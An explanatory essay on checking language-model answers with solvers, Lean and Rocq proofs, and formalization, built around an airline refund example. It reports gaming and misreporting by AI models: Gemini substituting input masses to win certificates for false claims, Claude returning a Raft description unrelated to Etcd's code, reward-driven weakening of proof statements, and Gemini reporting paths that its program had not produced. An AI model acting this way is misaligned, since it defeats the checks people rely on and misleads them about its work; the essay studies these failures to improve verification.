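If the model can change the problem, a certificate doesn't show that it solved the original one. *Structural Certification for Reliable Physical Design with Language Models* (Vyas and Stoev, 2026) demonstrates this with a checker for physics problems. In one task, two objects had fixed masses of 36 and 29 solar masses, and the model had to confirm that their chirp mass, a quantity astronomers calculate from the two masses, was 50 solar masses. The correct value is 28.1, so the right response was to refuse.

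The checker let the model enter the masses. In 10 of 15 trials on three tasks like this one, Gemini 2.5 Flash obtained a certificate for a false claim. It could do so by replacing the masses with a pair that had the desired chirp mass. The physics in those certificates was correct, but the certificates described different objects from the ones in the claim.

Vyas and Stoev then changed the checker so that it read the fixed values from the task and computed the result itself. They recorded no false certificates in 80 trials, including 15 with a bug deliberately put back into the surrounding software. That result is still compatible with a failure rate of almost 4%. The design is a better reason for confidence, because the model cannot enter the values it would need to change.

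The loop also made the model more useful. On 50 tasks that had a solution, it produced a certified design for 44, while the model alone produced a valid design for 26. In one of the other six cases, the system wrongly declared the task impossible. This was a definite but false answer, though Vyas and Stoev describe it as an error in the safe direction. The guarantee does not prevent such errors because it covers only the certified designs.

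The refund assistant could fail in the same way. Suppose a checker takes the ticket price and the refund from the model and confirms that they differ by $75. The model could get a $240 refund approved by entering a false price of $315. To prevent this, the software should take the price from the booking record.

### Proofs and the kernel that checks them

Proof assistants extend this kind of checking to almost any statement that a person can express precisely. A user, or a language model, writes a statement and a proof in a formal language, and the software checks every step. Lean and Rocq are the two most relevant here. This Lean theorem covers the same case as the solver's second answer:

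```lean
theorem no_fee (fee delayed : Prop)
    (rule : fee → ¬delayed) (d : delayed) : ¬fee :=
  fun f => rule f d
```

The first line introduces two statements, "fee" and "delayed". The second line assumes the rule that if the fee applies, then the airline did not delay the flight, and `d`, a proof that the airline did delay it. The claim that the fee does not apply comes after the last colon on that line. The third line is the proof.

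A part of Lean called the kernel checks the proof in these steps:

1. `f` stands for a supposed proof that the fee applies.
2. `rule` accepts a proof of "fee" and yields a proof of "not delayed", so `rule f` proves "not delayed".
3. Lean defines "not delayed" to mean that any proof of "delayed" leads to a contradiction. Since `d` is such a proof, `rule f d` is a contradiction.
4. Supposing that the fee applies has led to a contradiction, which is what "not fee" means. This matches the claim, so the kernel accepts the theorem.

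If the model had written `rule d f`, Lean would have rejected it, because `rule` needs a proof of "fee" and `d` proves something else.

Real proofs are far longer, and people and models write them using large, complicated programs that fill in the steps. A bug in one of those programs can't get an invalid proof accepted, because the kernel, a comparatively small program with a fixed set of rules, still checks the output.

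A proof from an unreliable model is as good as any other once the kernel has accepted it, because the kernel's verdict depends only on the statement and the proof, not on who wrote them or how many attempts failed. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) says of language models that write proofs, "It doesn't matter if they hallucinate nonsense". Hallucinations do matter with a weaker checker. If a checker wrongly accepts one bad answer in a hundred, a model that produces a thousand bad answers will get about ten accepted.

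A second language model is a weaker checker than computation or formal proof. Le Duc and Liberti (2025), in *Mathematics with large language models as provers and verifiers*, had one copy of GPT-5 write proofs and another criticize them. An accepted proof then had to pass Lean, and a person had to compare its premises and conclusion with the original theorem. Because these last two stages were unfinished, they warned readers not to take any of the proofs as correct yet.

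### What machine-checked proofs have delivered

Such proofs have become much larger. The 2005 proof of the four-colour theorem in Rocq, a landmark, took about 60,000 lines, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026). Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, from November 2026, has 17.4 million lines of Lean. Six checkers have accepted it, according to Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026). A team of Claude agents also translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean in just under two weeks, using about six billion output tokens, according to Anthropic's account of the project.

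Proofs about software have also advanced quickly. In one standard approach, a tool turns a program and its specification into a list of statements to prove. In June 2026, slides from Lean (2026) still noted that this approach had not scaled in proof assistants. Four months later, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) described how Claude had proved security properties of 123 widely tested open-source libraries. Anthropic did the work with Theorem, a formal methods company.

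The libraries all belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs open-source software on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to look for crashes. Each library has entry points, which are small programs that pass the generated data to part of the library. Trying every possible input is infeasible, because the number of possible inputs of up to 64 megabytes has more than 150 million digits.

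The researchers turned these tests into statements about all inputs. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the property is that for any input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. A memory-safety error occurs when a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't, which attackers can often exploit. An assertion is a condition the programmer wrote into the code as a check. Claude wrote proofs of this property for 239 entry points, and Rocq's kernel checked them.

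The proofs are about the compiled program, the machine instructions that a processor actually carries out. They assume a model of the machine with these features:

- a processor of the RISC-V type
- a program with a single thread, meaning that it does one thing at a time
- static linking, where the program file already contains all the library code it needs
- a fixed amount of memory, and an operating system that behaves as the model of Linux describes

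The formal verification took a few weeks, whereas such work used to require years of expert effort. It produced about 180 million lines of proof (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*). A program of 18,000 instructions needed around 600,000 lines of proof, or 33 per instruction (OpenNET, 2026, *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI*).

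Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the earlier testing had missed. One was a buffer overflow, a type of memory-safety error, in libexpat, a library for reading structured text. This is good evidence that the proofs cover more than the tests did. Some of the proofs therefore apply only to the repaired code, so they don't help anyone still running an older copy of those libraries. Claude found no proof for some entry points, and Anthropic has published the specifications for those too.

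### Outside the guarantee

Most people don't run these libraries on the kind of machine that the proofs assume. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) cites Anthropic's acknowledgement that typical users have x86 or ARM processors. Their programs also load a different standard library, glibc, at runtime. OpenNET adds that the proofs don't cover multithreading problems or faulty hardware.

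Extending such proofs to ordinary computers is hard. Leip gives the example of a function that compares two pieces of text. A simple version for RISC-V has 14 instructions, while the version glibc selects for his team's x86 processor has 316. His team has proved a security property for one complete x86 program with glibc, but the proof assumes a specific type of processor and no outside interference with the program, and it doesn't rule out a crash during startup.

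Google DeepMind verified the ARM machine code behind the encryption in Signal, a messaging app that people use every day (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026, *AlphaProof Code*). It proved, among other things, that someone who steals today's keys can't use them to read earlier messages. Such a proof covers much more of the program's behavior than a proof that it never crashes.

A program can pass Anthropic's no-crash test and still do the wrong thing. For example, a refund program that charges everyone $75 would pass. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with such bugs, in which software breaks the implicit rules for how it should behave. They rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect. To rule them out, someone has to write the rules down. The October project also did this in a few cases. In one, Claude proved that the compression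 code in the Linux kernel follows the published standard for its data format.

It also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language and proved that the interpreter follows a formal description of Python's behaviour. To check the description, the researchers ran more than 1.7 million random programs in both the new interpreter and the usual one. The results matched in 99.95% of cases, and the remaining 850 or so were all known edge cases. Testing was needed because no proof can establish that a description matches an existing program that nobody has formally described.

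### What must still be trusted

Even when a proof assistant accepts a proof, several things could still be wrong:

- The kernel may have a bug. Rocq's developers keep a public list of past bugs that made it possible to prove a contradiction, from which any statement follows. Checking a proof with several independently written kernels reduces this risk, since they are unlikely to share the same bug.
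- Someone may have added an axiom, a statement that the kernel accepts without proof. Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem uses only Lean's three standard ones.
- A step may be missing. In Lean, the word `sorry` takes the place of any unfinished proof. Lean gives a warning but still processes the file, so a script that checks only for errors will let it through. The list of axioms reveals it.
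- A compiler may have made a mistake when it translated the kernel into machine code. Lean also has a shortcut, `native_decide`, that settles a question by running compiled code, and a proof that uses it depends on much more of the compiler. A proof about a program's source code depends on the compiler for that program as well, which is one reason to verify the machine code instead.
- The hardware may not behave as the proof assumes. A processor can have design faults, and memory can occasionally change by accident.
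- The statement may not be the one that people wanted. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, stress that a checked proof covers only its own model and specification. In October 2026, about 38 of 290 Lean files that accompanied OpenAI's mathematics papers did not state the theorem in the paper, as Novaknown reports.

People can examine these assumptions because they are much shorter than the proofs. For Signal, the proofs are about 6.5 million lines long, but they depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description. To trust the result, a reader needs to check only those 26,000 lines and Lean itself.

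### Applying the checks to a refund

Each check stops some errors in the refund calculation and lets others through:

| Check | An error it stops | An error it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted output | A fare type that doesn't exist | The wrong fare type for this ticket |
| Lookup and types | An invented booking number; subtracting a date from a price | Adding the fee instead of deducting it |
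| Running a program | 240 − 75 = 155 | A formula without the delay exception |
| Solver with certificate | A set of rules that charges a fee after an airline delay | A program that doesn't follow those rules |
| Proof about the program | Any price or date for which the program breaks the written rule | A mistake in the written rule |

Suppose the program now includes the delay exception and gives the right answer in every example so far. It still fails when a ticket costs less than the fee. If a $60 Saver ticket incurs the $75 fee, the program computes a refund of −$15, so the customer would owe the airline money. The type checker doesn't flag this, and the subtraction is correct.

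An attempt to prove that refunds are never negative would fail, and a solver could return the $60 ticket as a counterexample. The airline can also find the errors without either, by running the program on every possible case. If its tickets cost at most $2,000, there are 200,001 possible prices in whole cents, including zero, and four combinations of early or late cancellation with or without an airline delay. A computer can run all 800,004 cases in a few seconds. The program gives a negative refund in 7,500 of them, which are all the prices below $75 with a late cancellation and no airline delay. The airline then has to decide what the refund should be in those cases, for example zero.

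When the inputs are this limited, running every case establishes the program's results as well as a proof would. A formal proof is worth the extra effort when there are too many cases to run, as with the 64-megabyte files. The airline's rule has only a few branches, so a proof about the compiled program would be excessive unless Claude or a similar model could produce it with very little effort.

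The model still has to identify which booking the customer means and what they want to cancel, and none of these checks can confirm that it has done so correctly.

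## Making sure the thing checked is the thing asked

A checker can only process formal statements, but customers ask questions and airlines write rules in ordinary language. A person or a model has to translate both into formal statements, a step called formalization. If the translation changes the meaning, the checker's proof can be correct but answer a different question from the one the customer asked.

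Suppose a programmer codes the Saver fare's free cancellation period, "within 24 hours of booking", as "within one calendar day". The program subtracts the booking date from the cancellation date and charges the $75 fee only if the difference is more than one day. For a $240 ticket on a flight that wasn't delayed, this gives:

| Booked | Cancelled | Hours between | Correct refund | Program's refund |
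|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 9:00 | Tuesday 8:00 | 23 | $240 | $240 |
| Monday 9:00 | Tuesday 18:00 | 33 | $165 | $240 |
| Monday 0:30 | Tuesday 23:30 | 47 | $165 | $240 |
| Monday 9:00 | Wednesday 10:00 | 49 | $165 | $165 |

A proof assistant would accept a proof that the program follows the coded rule for every pair of dates. But if customers book evenly throughout the day, the program gives the wrong refund to three quarters of those who cancel 30 hours later, which costs the airline money. If the programmer had coded the rule as "on the same date", a customer who booked at 11 p.m. and cancelled at 1 a.m. would lose $75 instead.

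Mathematical statements can go wrong just as easily. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives three Lean versions of the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set, such as the numbers from 0 to 1, attains its maximum. The faithful version states that there is some point *x* where the function's value is at least as high as at every point *y*. Another version swaps the order, so that for every *y* there is some *x* where the value is at least as high. This is trivially true, because *x* can be *y*. The third is false because it doesn't require the set to contain any points. Lean accepts all three as well-formed statements, and it would accept a proof of the trivial one.

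### A system that proves its answers about tables

EG-VAR, the system that Ren tested on altered tables, shows clearly which parts of this problem a proof can solve. For the question "Which crater has the largest diameter?", it works like this:

1. The question becomes a formal goal: find a name and a value, with verified evidence that the crater of that name has the largest diameter.
2. A language model requests a query, such as the highest entry in the diameter column and the name in the same row.
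3. Ordinary software runs the query and records the result, "Cleopatra, 78", as attested. The model can't create such a record.
4. A mapping written for this table connects cells to claims about the world. Here it states that the name column identifies the crater, so the two cells together show that Cleopatra is the largest.
5. The model writes a proof that combines these facts, and Lean's kernel checks it. If the kernel accepts the proof, the system publishes the answer as "verified". Otherwise the model tries again, and after a fixed number of attempts the system abstains.

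Only one rule in the Lean code can create verified evidence from a query, and it requires an attested result. Evidence can also have a lower grade, such as "plausible", which the system can never raise. Anyone with the published files can recheck an answer without running the model.

Ren proves that every verified answer from the system rests on a query that really ran, together with the approved mappings and Lean's usual axioms, and that every step of the answer's reasoning is valid under those axioms. A model that ignores what it has looked up therefore can't get its answer verified. In one test, Ren changed Egypt's population in a table to 12. Claude Sonnet looked up Egypt and Yemen, received 12 and 25,252,000, and still answered in all three attempts that Egypt had more people. EG-VAR answered Yemen each time, because no valid proof from the table supported Egypt.

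EG-VAR also followed the altered tables when the model translated the questions itself. Claude Haiku, a smaller model, always followed them when it had tools, so the proof checker made a difference only for Sonnet. The largest alterations misled Sonnet in one of five subject areas, although Ren had predicted at least three.

Ren also tested Sonnet on 120 questions about unaltered tables:

| Set-up | Answers that match the reference |
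|---|---|
| Table only | 107 |
| Table and tools | 114 |
| EG-VAR, with the correct formal question supplied | 120 |
| EG-VAR, with the model translating the question | 101 |

The perfect score came from a test in which the formal questions had been prepared in advance, so the system couldn't misunderstand them. That advantage explains at least some of the six extra answers. One question asked which "time" had the lowest magnitude, and the model with ordinary tools gave a time of day when the reference answer was a date. Another asked for a difference in "total goals", and the same model answered 6 instead of 7. When EG-VAR had to translate that question itself, it used the column for league goals and also answered 6.

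Of the 19 answers that EG-VAR missed in the last row, Ren attributes four to mistakes in translation, which is the published error rate of 3.3%. In five others, the system chose a different but defensible reading. Two involved faults in the benchmark, and in the remaining eight the system gave no answer. The system published 112 verified answers, and four of them were clearly wrong. In one, the model dropped "top 5" from a question about the top five oil companies. In another, it left out the condition that the mountains be in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, although its notes included that condition.

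The published translation error rate for the stronger Claude Opus is 1.7%, or two questions in 120. Ren ran Opus only on the nine questions where Sonnet had made a translation error or failed to finish, so this figure assumes Opus would have made no translation errors on the other 111. With so few questions, even Sonnet's 3.3% is compatible with a true rate of about 8%.

### What Ren's theorems leave out

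The theorems do not cover errors in translating the question, errors in the mappings, or false data in the table. They also assume that the software running the queries works correctly. If a mapping uses the wrong column for a country's name, the system can verify a false claim about that country.

Language models did most of the auditing of the mappings that Ren calls "audited". Claude Sonnet drafted them, GPT-5.4 critiqued them, and Lean checked that they were well-formed. Ren reviewed acceptance rates and recurring faults for whole batches, but did not edit individual entries. An airline with one fare table could have a person check every mapping, which would be a much better basis for a guarantee.

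This is also a single study by one author, on a small benchmark where most questions needed only one query. It is good evidence that software can tie answers to a source, but weak evidence of how often models would misread customers' questions. With ordinary tools and no proofs, the same model gave 13 more right answers than the fully automatic system and only six wrong ones. EG-VAR's main advantage is that an auditor can see which formal question it answered and where the data came from.

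### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, sells a service that checks a model's answers against a company's written policy. AWS demonstrates it with an airline policy that requires customers to report misspelled names within 24 hours of buying a ticket. An, Bayless and colleagues explain how the service works in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*.

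In the first stage, before any customer asks a question, software splits the policy into passages. A language model turns each passage into variables, such as whether the airline caused a delay, and logical rules that connect them. The software then merges variables with similar meanings and combines the rules. It uses fixed templates to put the rules into English for staff, so no language model can misdescribe them. Staff can correct the rules and test them on examples.

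When the assistant answers a customer, several language models, three in the published tests, separately translate the answer into premises and a conclusion. A solver that can handle numbers as well as true-or-false statements compares the translations. By default, they must all agree before the solver tests the claim against the policy. For the Saver rules, the main results would be:

| Result | Meaning | Example |
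|---|---|---|
| Valid | The conclusion must be true | "You cancelled after three days and we did not delay your flight, so the fee applies." |
| Invalid | The conclusion must be false | "You cancelled after we delayed your flight by four hours, so the fee applies." |
| Satisfiable | It could be either | "You cancelled after three days, so the fee applies." |
| Translation ambiguous | The translations differ | "You cancelled within a day, so there is no fee." |

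The solver can find exceptions that models miss. In an example from An and colleagues, a senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough to enter a park in the low season. It is, because a senior who buys 15 discounted credits for $9 pays $35.34 in total, even though using credits reduces the senior discount. The normal senior price is $35.75 with tax, and Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 both wrongly judged "no" to be a valid answer. The solver found the cheaper combination.

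A valid result covers only what the policy's variables can express. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note". The service might accept this claim if no variable records whether a note is genuine. The service only reports its findings, so the airline's own software has to block the answer or have the model rewrite it.

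### What the advertised 99% measures

In *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), AWS promises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". In the research paper, the figure above 99% is for a measure that An and colleagues call soundness, which is one minus the fraction of all checked statements that are wrong but approved by the service. A service that never approved anything would therefore score 100%. This is much weaker than Imamura's notion of soundness, which requires every definite answer to be correct.

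The main test had 1,689 statements, of which 1,131 were valid and 558 were not:

| Method | Valid statements approved | Other statements approved | Errors among approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's checks, three translations agree | 169 | 10 | 5.6% |
| Amazon's checks, one translation | 317 | 27 | 7.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 judges directly, with extended thinking | 622 | 49 | 7.3% |

(The last column is calculated from the others.)

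With three translations, the soundness score was 99.4%. But the service approved only 15% of the valid statements, and about one approval in 18 was wrong. Accuracy was 42%, if that means the share of all statements classified correctly. The solver's logic is exact, so the wrong approvals must come from the translation of the policy or the statement, or from errors in the benchmark's labels.

Whether the service is worth using depends on what happens to rejected answers. Its false acceptance rate was 1.8%, compared with 8.8% when Claude judged answers directly, a real improvement if the assistant produces many wrong answers. The solver's explanations may help the assistant rewrite rejected answers, but an airline that sent every one to a human agent would need many agents. The figures are Amazon's own, and there seems to be no published independent test. AWS notes in *Automated Reasoning checks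 in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) that the quality of the results depends on how well the customer defines the policy.

### How often translations change the meaning

Translation errors are especially common when the original statement is wrong, which is when a checker is needed. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proof steps into Lean. Experts found that the system misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps (2%) and 22 of 117 incorrect ones (19%). A common cause was the system correcting a small slip, such as a missing operation on a matrix.

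Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026), in *FaithformBench*, call this silent correction and detect it without human graders. They took 12,784 steps from correct mathematical solutions and had a language model subtly alter each one to make it false. Eight systems then translated both versions. If a prover can prove the translation of a false step, the translation must have changed the meaning. Three language models judged that nearly 98% of the alterations had worked, so few of the detected cases can be false alarms.

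In one example, the altered step was that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 45). Kimina, a model specially trained for formalization, translated *x* as a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false step became provable.

All four specially trained systems in the study often turned false statements into true ones when translating them. Goedel, the best of the four at translating correct steps, did this most often on the three harder sets of problems. Cornish and colleagues suggest that these corrections are a side effect of training the systems to produce provable statements. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, made them less often. The test gives only a minimum error rate, because a translation can also change the meaning without making a false statement true.

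Silent correction could defeat the refund assistant's checks. Suppose the assistant tells a customer, "You cancelled after 20 hours, so the fee applies." If the translator changes 20 to 30 to make the sentence consistent with the rules, the checker will approve the wrong answer.

Passing a syntax check is weak evidence that a formal translation is faithful to its source. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study in which 89.5% of an agent's Lean translations of graduate-level mathematics compiled, but only 60.5% were faithful. They also cite a test in which models wrote formal descriptions of real software systems. Nearly all the descriptions had correct syntax, but they scored only about 46% for agreement with the code.

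A second language model can review a translation, but it may miss some of the errors. In *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*, Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026) gave models 460 mathematical statements with their Lean translations and the relevant definitions. GPT-6 Astra correctly judged whether a translation was faithful about 93% of the time, averaged over faithful and unfaithful translations. But it found every error in only 34% of the unfaithful ones, and in under 5% of those with two or more errors. A developer who fixes only the errors the model finds will often leave others in place.

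The models also rarely identified cases where they lacked the information to judge. Feng and colleagues removed the surrounding text from some statements, leaving 85 open to conflicting readings. Astra identified only 28% of these as undecidable. When given text that settled the meaning one way or the other, it judged both versions correctly in 97% of cases. The airline should therefore give a reviewing model its definitions as well as its rules, including whether "booking" means the reservation or the payment.

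### Catching a bad translation

The simplest remedy is to translate a statement several times and compare the results. In Amazon's test, requiring three translations to agree cut wrong approvals from 27 to 10, but it also cut correct approvals from 317 to 169. Comparison catches a mistake only if the models don't all make it. If all three models turn "24 hours" into "one calendar day", their translations will match even though the rule is wrong.

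Disagreement can also show that the original text is unclear. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) applies this idea to 64 safety requirements for a dialysis machine, using a model set to vary its translations and a solver to compare them. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) compares translations of rules about sequences of events and uses the differences to correct them. It reached 96.4% and 100% accuracy on two strictly filtered sets of examples, but these figures apply to unusually clear sentences, because its developers had first removed 48% of the benchmark data as ambiguous or inconsistent.

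Another method translates the formal rule back into words, formalizes those words again, and checks whether the two formal versions are equivalent. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett) applied this method to 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law. The two versions were equivalent for 45% to 66% of rules, depending on the model and the area of law. Having a model repair the failures raised these rates substantially. Rules that still failed after repair were 1.4 to 2.5 times as likely to have changed in meaning as rules that passed, as judged by a separate language model.

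This test can miss an error in the first translation. Suppose that translation wrongly gives the refund rule as "within one calendar day". An accurate translation back into words might be "no later than the day after booking". Formalizing that sentence gives the same wrong rule, so the two formal versions agree. Amrollahi and colleagues therefore treat agreement as necessary but not sufficient. The airline should also compare the new wording with the original, which a fare expert can do without reading any logic.

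Examples are even easier for people to check. When two formal versions of a rule differ, a solver can often find a case where they give different results, such as a ticket booked on Monday at 9:00 and cancelled on Tuesday at 18:00. The expert only has to say what the refund should be. Amazon's service can similarly generate test cases from the rules. The expected answers must come from someone who knows the fares, because a wrong rule will pass a test whose expected answer was generated from that rule.

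Human reviewers also make mistakes. Feng and colleagues describe a theorem in ProofNet, a benchmark made by experts, that was meant to cover both real and complex numbers. The published Lean version covered only complex numbers, and other experts later corrected it. Nobody can review the translation of every customer's question. Review is most practical for rules, which the airline has to translate only once and can then use for thousands of customers.

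The airline can, however, reduce how much of each question the model has to translate. The software can take the ticket price and booking time from the booking record, so the model only has to identify the booking and what the customer wants to cancel. This also prevents the model from entering false values, as Gemini did in the physics tests by Vyas and Stoev.

### Is specification now the hard part?

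Tolmach and Klaus, of the company Runtime Verification, argue that specification is now the bottleneck because AI has made proofs so much easier to produce. They were responding to a post by Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. Cherny had asked Claude Opus 5.5 to formalize the code of a software kit, and a couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of bug fixes.

They see two gaps between such a proof and a guarantee. The formal model may not match the program, and the property proved may not be the one people wanted. For the first, they cite a test in which Claude had to describe how the software Etcd implements Raft, a published method for keeping copies of data consistent. Claude essentially returned the description from the original Raft paper, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. The second gap can arise because an agent rewarded for completing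 proofs has a reason to weaken the statement until it is easy to prove.

Tolmach and Klaus accept that Cherny's bugs were real. Formalization makes a person or language model write down their assumptions, which can reveal mistakes even when the formal model is only an approximation. The dispute is therefore mostly about what to conclude when no bug turns up. A developer can confirm a suspected bug by running the real program, so an inaccurate formal model only wastes some time on false alarms. A proof that there are no bugs lacks this safeguard, because an inaccurate formal model may omit the part of the program that fails.

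Tolmach and Klaus recommend translating code with conventional software based on a precise definition of the programming language when a guarantee is needed. Developers can prove such a translator correct, or at least fix each error once for all programs. A check that takes less work is to compare the formal model with the real program on generated inputs, as Anthropic did for Python. *Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026), which uses language models for the translation, states that its method does not verify the original program end to end.

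Better translators will not settle what a rule ought to say. Fedorin (2026) argues in *So You Want to Build a Mainstream Formally Verifiable Language* that this usually depends on the world outside the software, so it isn't a purely technical problem. If the Saver rules don't specify whether the 24 hours start at reservation or payment, no solver can find the answer in the text. But trying to write the rule formally will expose the omission, so the airline can decide before a customer loses $75 over it.

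## Using tools to detect and correct errors

Once the airline has settled what its rules mean, its software can use checkers to repair wrong answers as well as block them. The usual method is a loop:

1. The model proposes an answer, such as a short program that calculates refunds.
2. A checker tests it.
3. If the test fails, the software sends the model the error message, for example "$240 ticket, airline delay: expected $240, got $165".
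4. The model revises its answer, and the checker tests the new version.
5. The loop ends when the checker accepts an answer. After a set number of failures, the system abstains.

The error message gives the model information it lacked or had failed to use. Developers can also leave out the checker and ask the model to review its answer and correct any mistakes. This method can be used for any kind of question, but it gives the model no new information.

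### A model that reviews its own work

*More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) calls feedback extrinsic if it comes from outside the model and intrinsic if the model generates it alone. Huang, Chen and colleagues found in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) that models struggled to correct their reasoning without external feedback, and sometimes did worse after trying. Gou and colleagues (2023) presented CRITIC, in which a model checks its draft with tools such as a search engine or a Python interpreter and then revises it.

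Models have since become better at noticing mistakes as they work. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) describes planting errors in models' reasoning. All the models recovered some of the time, but only R1, DeepSeek's reasoning model, did so without a meaningful loss of accuracy. Models also overlook their own errors more often than errors made by others. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) measures this gap as a "blind spot", which averaged 64.5% across the models tested and was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. The models were often able to correct the errors, since inserting a word such as "But" or "However" after the mistake made a correction more likely.

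A separate second look is riskier. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, had 29 open models answer questions and then reconsider without any outside help. In 39 of 82 combinations of model and test, accuracy fell. These three models all answered the same 1,319 school maths problems:

| Model | Right at first | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled | Right after revision |
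|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 230 (17%) | 381 | 44 | 567 (43%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 1,049 (80%) | 130 | 44 | 1,135 (86%) |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 1,220 (92%) | 27 | 31 | 1,216 (92%) |

If *A* is the initial accuracy, *R* the share of wrong answers that revision repairs and *H* the share of right answers that it spoils, accuracy changes by (1 − *A*)*R* − *AH*. Revision therefore helps only when *A* is below *R*/(*R* + *H*). Phi-4-reasoning-plus repaired 27% of its wrong answers and spoiled only 2.5% of its right ones, so its break-even point was about 91.5%. It started slightly above that, with twelve times as many right answers to spoil as wrong ones to repair. (About half of its first attempts also hit a limit on the length of its reasoning, so it might do better with more room.)

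The wording of the request also affects accuracy. Zhang tried five instructions with 11 models on a set of yes-or-no reading questions. All five lowered average accuracy, though the neutral wording lowered it least. Revising only doubtful answers may avoid some of this loss. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on those questions fell from 81% to 72% when it revised every answer, but reached 86% when a small program used features of the first answer to decide whether to revise. Zhang treats the 86% result as exploratory.

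Reasoning models can therefore correct many of their own mistakes, mostly before they give an answer. Asking a good model to reconsider its answer is of doubtful value, so an airline shouldn't count it as a check.

### What changes when a program runs

Gasparro and Ciancarini, in *Operability as Structural Grounding*, compared internal reasoning with outside feedback on two kinds of puzzle. In the first, the model had to find a way through a maze where it needed to collect keys to open doors. In the second, it had to schedule 10 or 14 jobs on a few machines by the earliest possible deadline. For the schedules, it could write rules in answer-set programming, a language in which the programmer states the conditions and a solver finds a solution that meets them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet attempted 45 mazes and 30 schedules with each method:

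| Method | Mazes solved | Schedules solved |
|---|---|---|
| Reason in prose | 71% | 23% |
| Write code and work out its result without running it | 56% | 13% |
| Write code, have software run it, and revise after errors | 100% | 97% |

The model often wrote a correct program for the maze and then gave the wrong path when asked what the program would produce. Gasparro and Ciancarini emphasize the increases from 56% to 100% and from 13% to 97%. But someone without an interpreter would ask the model to answer in prose, so the practical gains from using an interpreter are 29 and 74 percentage points.

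Only part of the gain came from correcting errors. With the solver, the model got 47% of schedules right on its first attempt, because the solver did the searching. Error messages and up to two more attempts raised this to 97%. When the first attempt failed, it was typically because the rules didn't fully prevent two jobs from using the same machine at once. The feedback could expose this formalization error only because the schedule was checked against the original conditions.

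Newer models that reason before answering solved the original mazes with all three methods. On harder mazes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved eight out of ten in prose and all ten by running code. When it had to trace its code without running it, it used up its 32,000 tokens every time and never gave an answer. Gemini 3 Flash solved all ten with every method. Gasparro and Ciancarini conclude that no amount of internal reasoning can replace the external loop, which seems too strong given Gemini's perfect score. They are more convincing when they argue that Gemini's account of its work was unreliable. Gemini wrote a program that finds the shortest path, but the paths it reported as the program's output, though valid, hadn't come from that program, since they were on average 4% longer than the shortest.

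### How far to trust an accepted answer

A checker that sometimes accepts wrong answers can still be useful. How useful depends on three numbers:

- *p* is the probability that the model's answer is right.
- *a* is the probability that the checker accepts a right answer.
- *b* is the false acceptance rate, the probability that it accepts a wrong one.

An answer is both right and accepted with probability *pa*, and both wrong and accepted with probability (1 − *p*)*b*. The share of accepted answers that are wrong is therefore:

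(1 − *p*)*b* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

*Probabilistic Guarantees for Reducing Contextual Hallucinations in LLMs* proves a version of this formula for model judges. Here are its results for a checker that accepts 95% of right answers:

| Chance that the model is right | Wrong share if *b* = 5% | Wrong share if *b* = 0.1% | Wrong share if *b* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.3% | 0.03% | 0 |
| 50% | 5% | 0.1% | 0 |
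| 5% | 50% | 2% | 0 |
| 1% | 84% | 9% | 0 |

The same checker can be very reliable on easy questions, while on hard ones only half the answers it accepts are right. For example, a checker might be 19 times as likely to accept a right answer as a wrong one. If the model is right only 5% of the time, it gives 19 wrong answers for every right one, so the checker accepts about as many wrong answers as right ones.

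The ratio *b*/*a* matters more than *b* alone, so a stricter checker isn't necessarily safer. With three translations, Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks approved 1.8% of the statements that weren't valid, but only 15% of the valid ones. This makes *b*/*a* 0.12, more than twice the ratio for the checker in the table. At the same rates, if only 5% of the statements had been valid, about 70% of the approvals would have been wrong.

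### Why retrying makes a leaky checker worse

If the checker rejects an answer, the system can try again instead of abstaining. Suppose *a* is 95% and each attempt at a question is independent of the others:

| Question and number of attempts | Right answer | Wrong answer | Abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (*p* = 50%), one attempt | 47.5% | 2.5% | 50% |
| Easy, up to 20 attempts | 95% | 5% | almost never |
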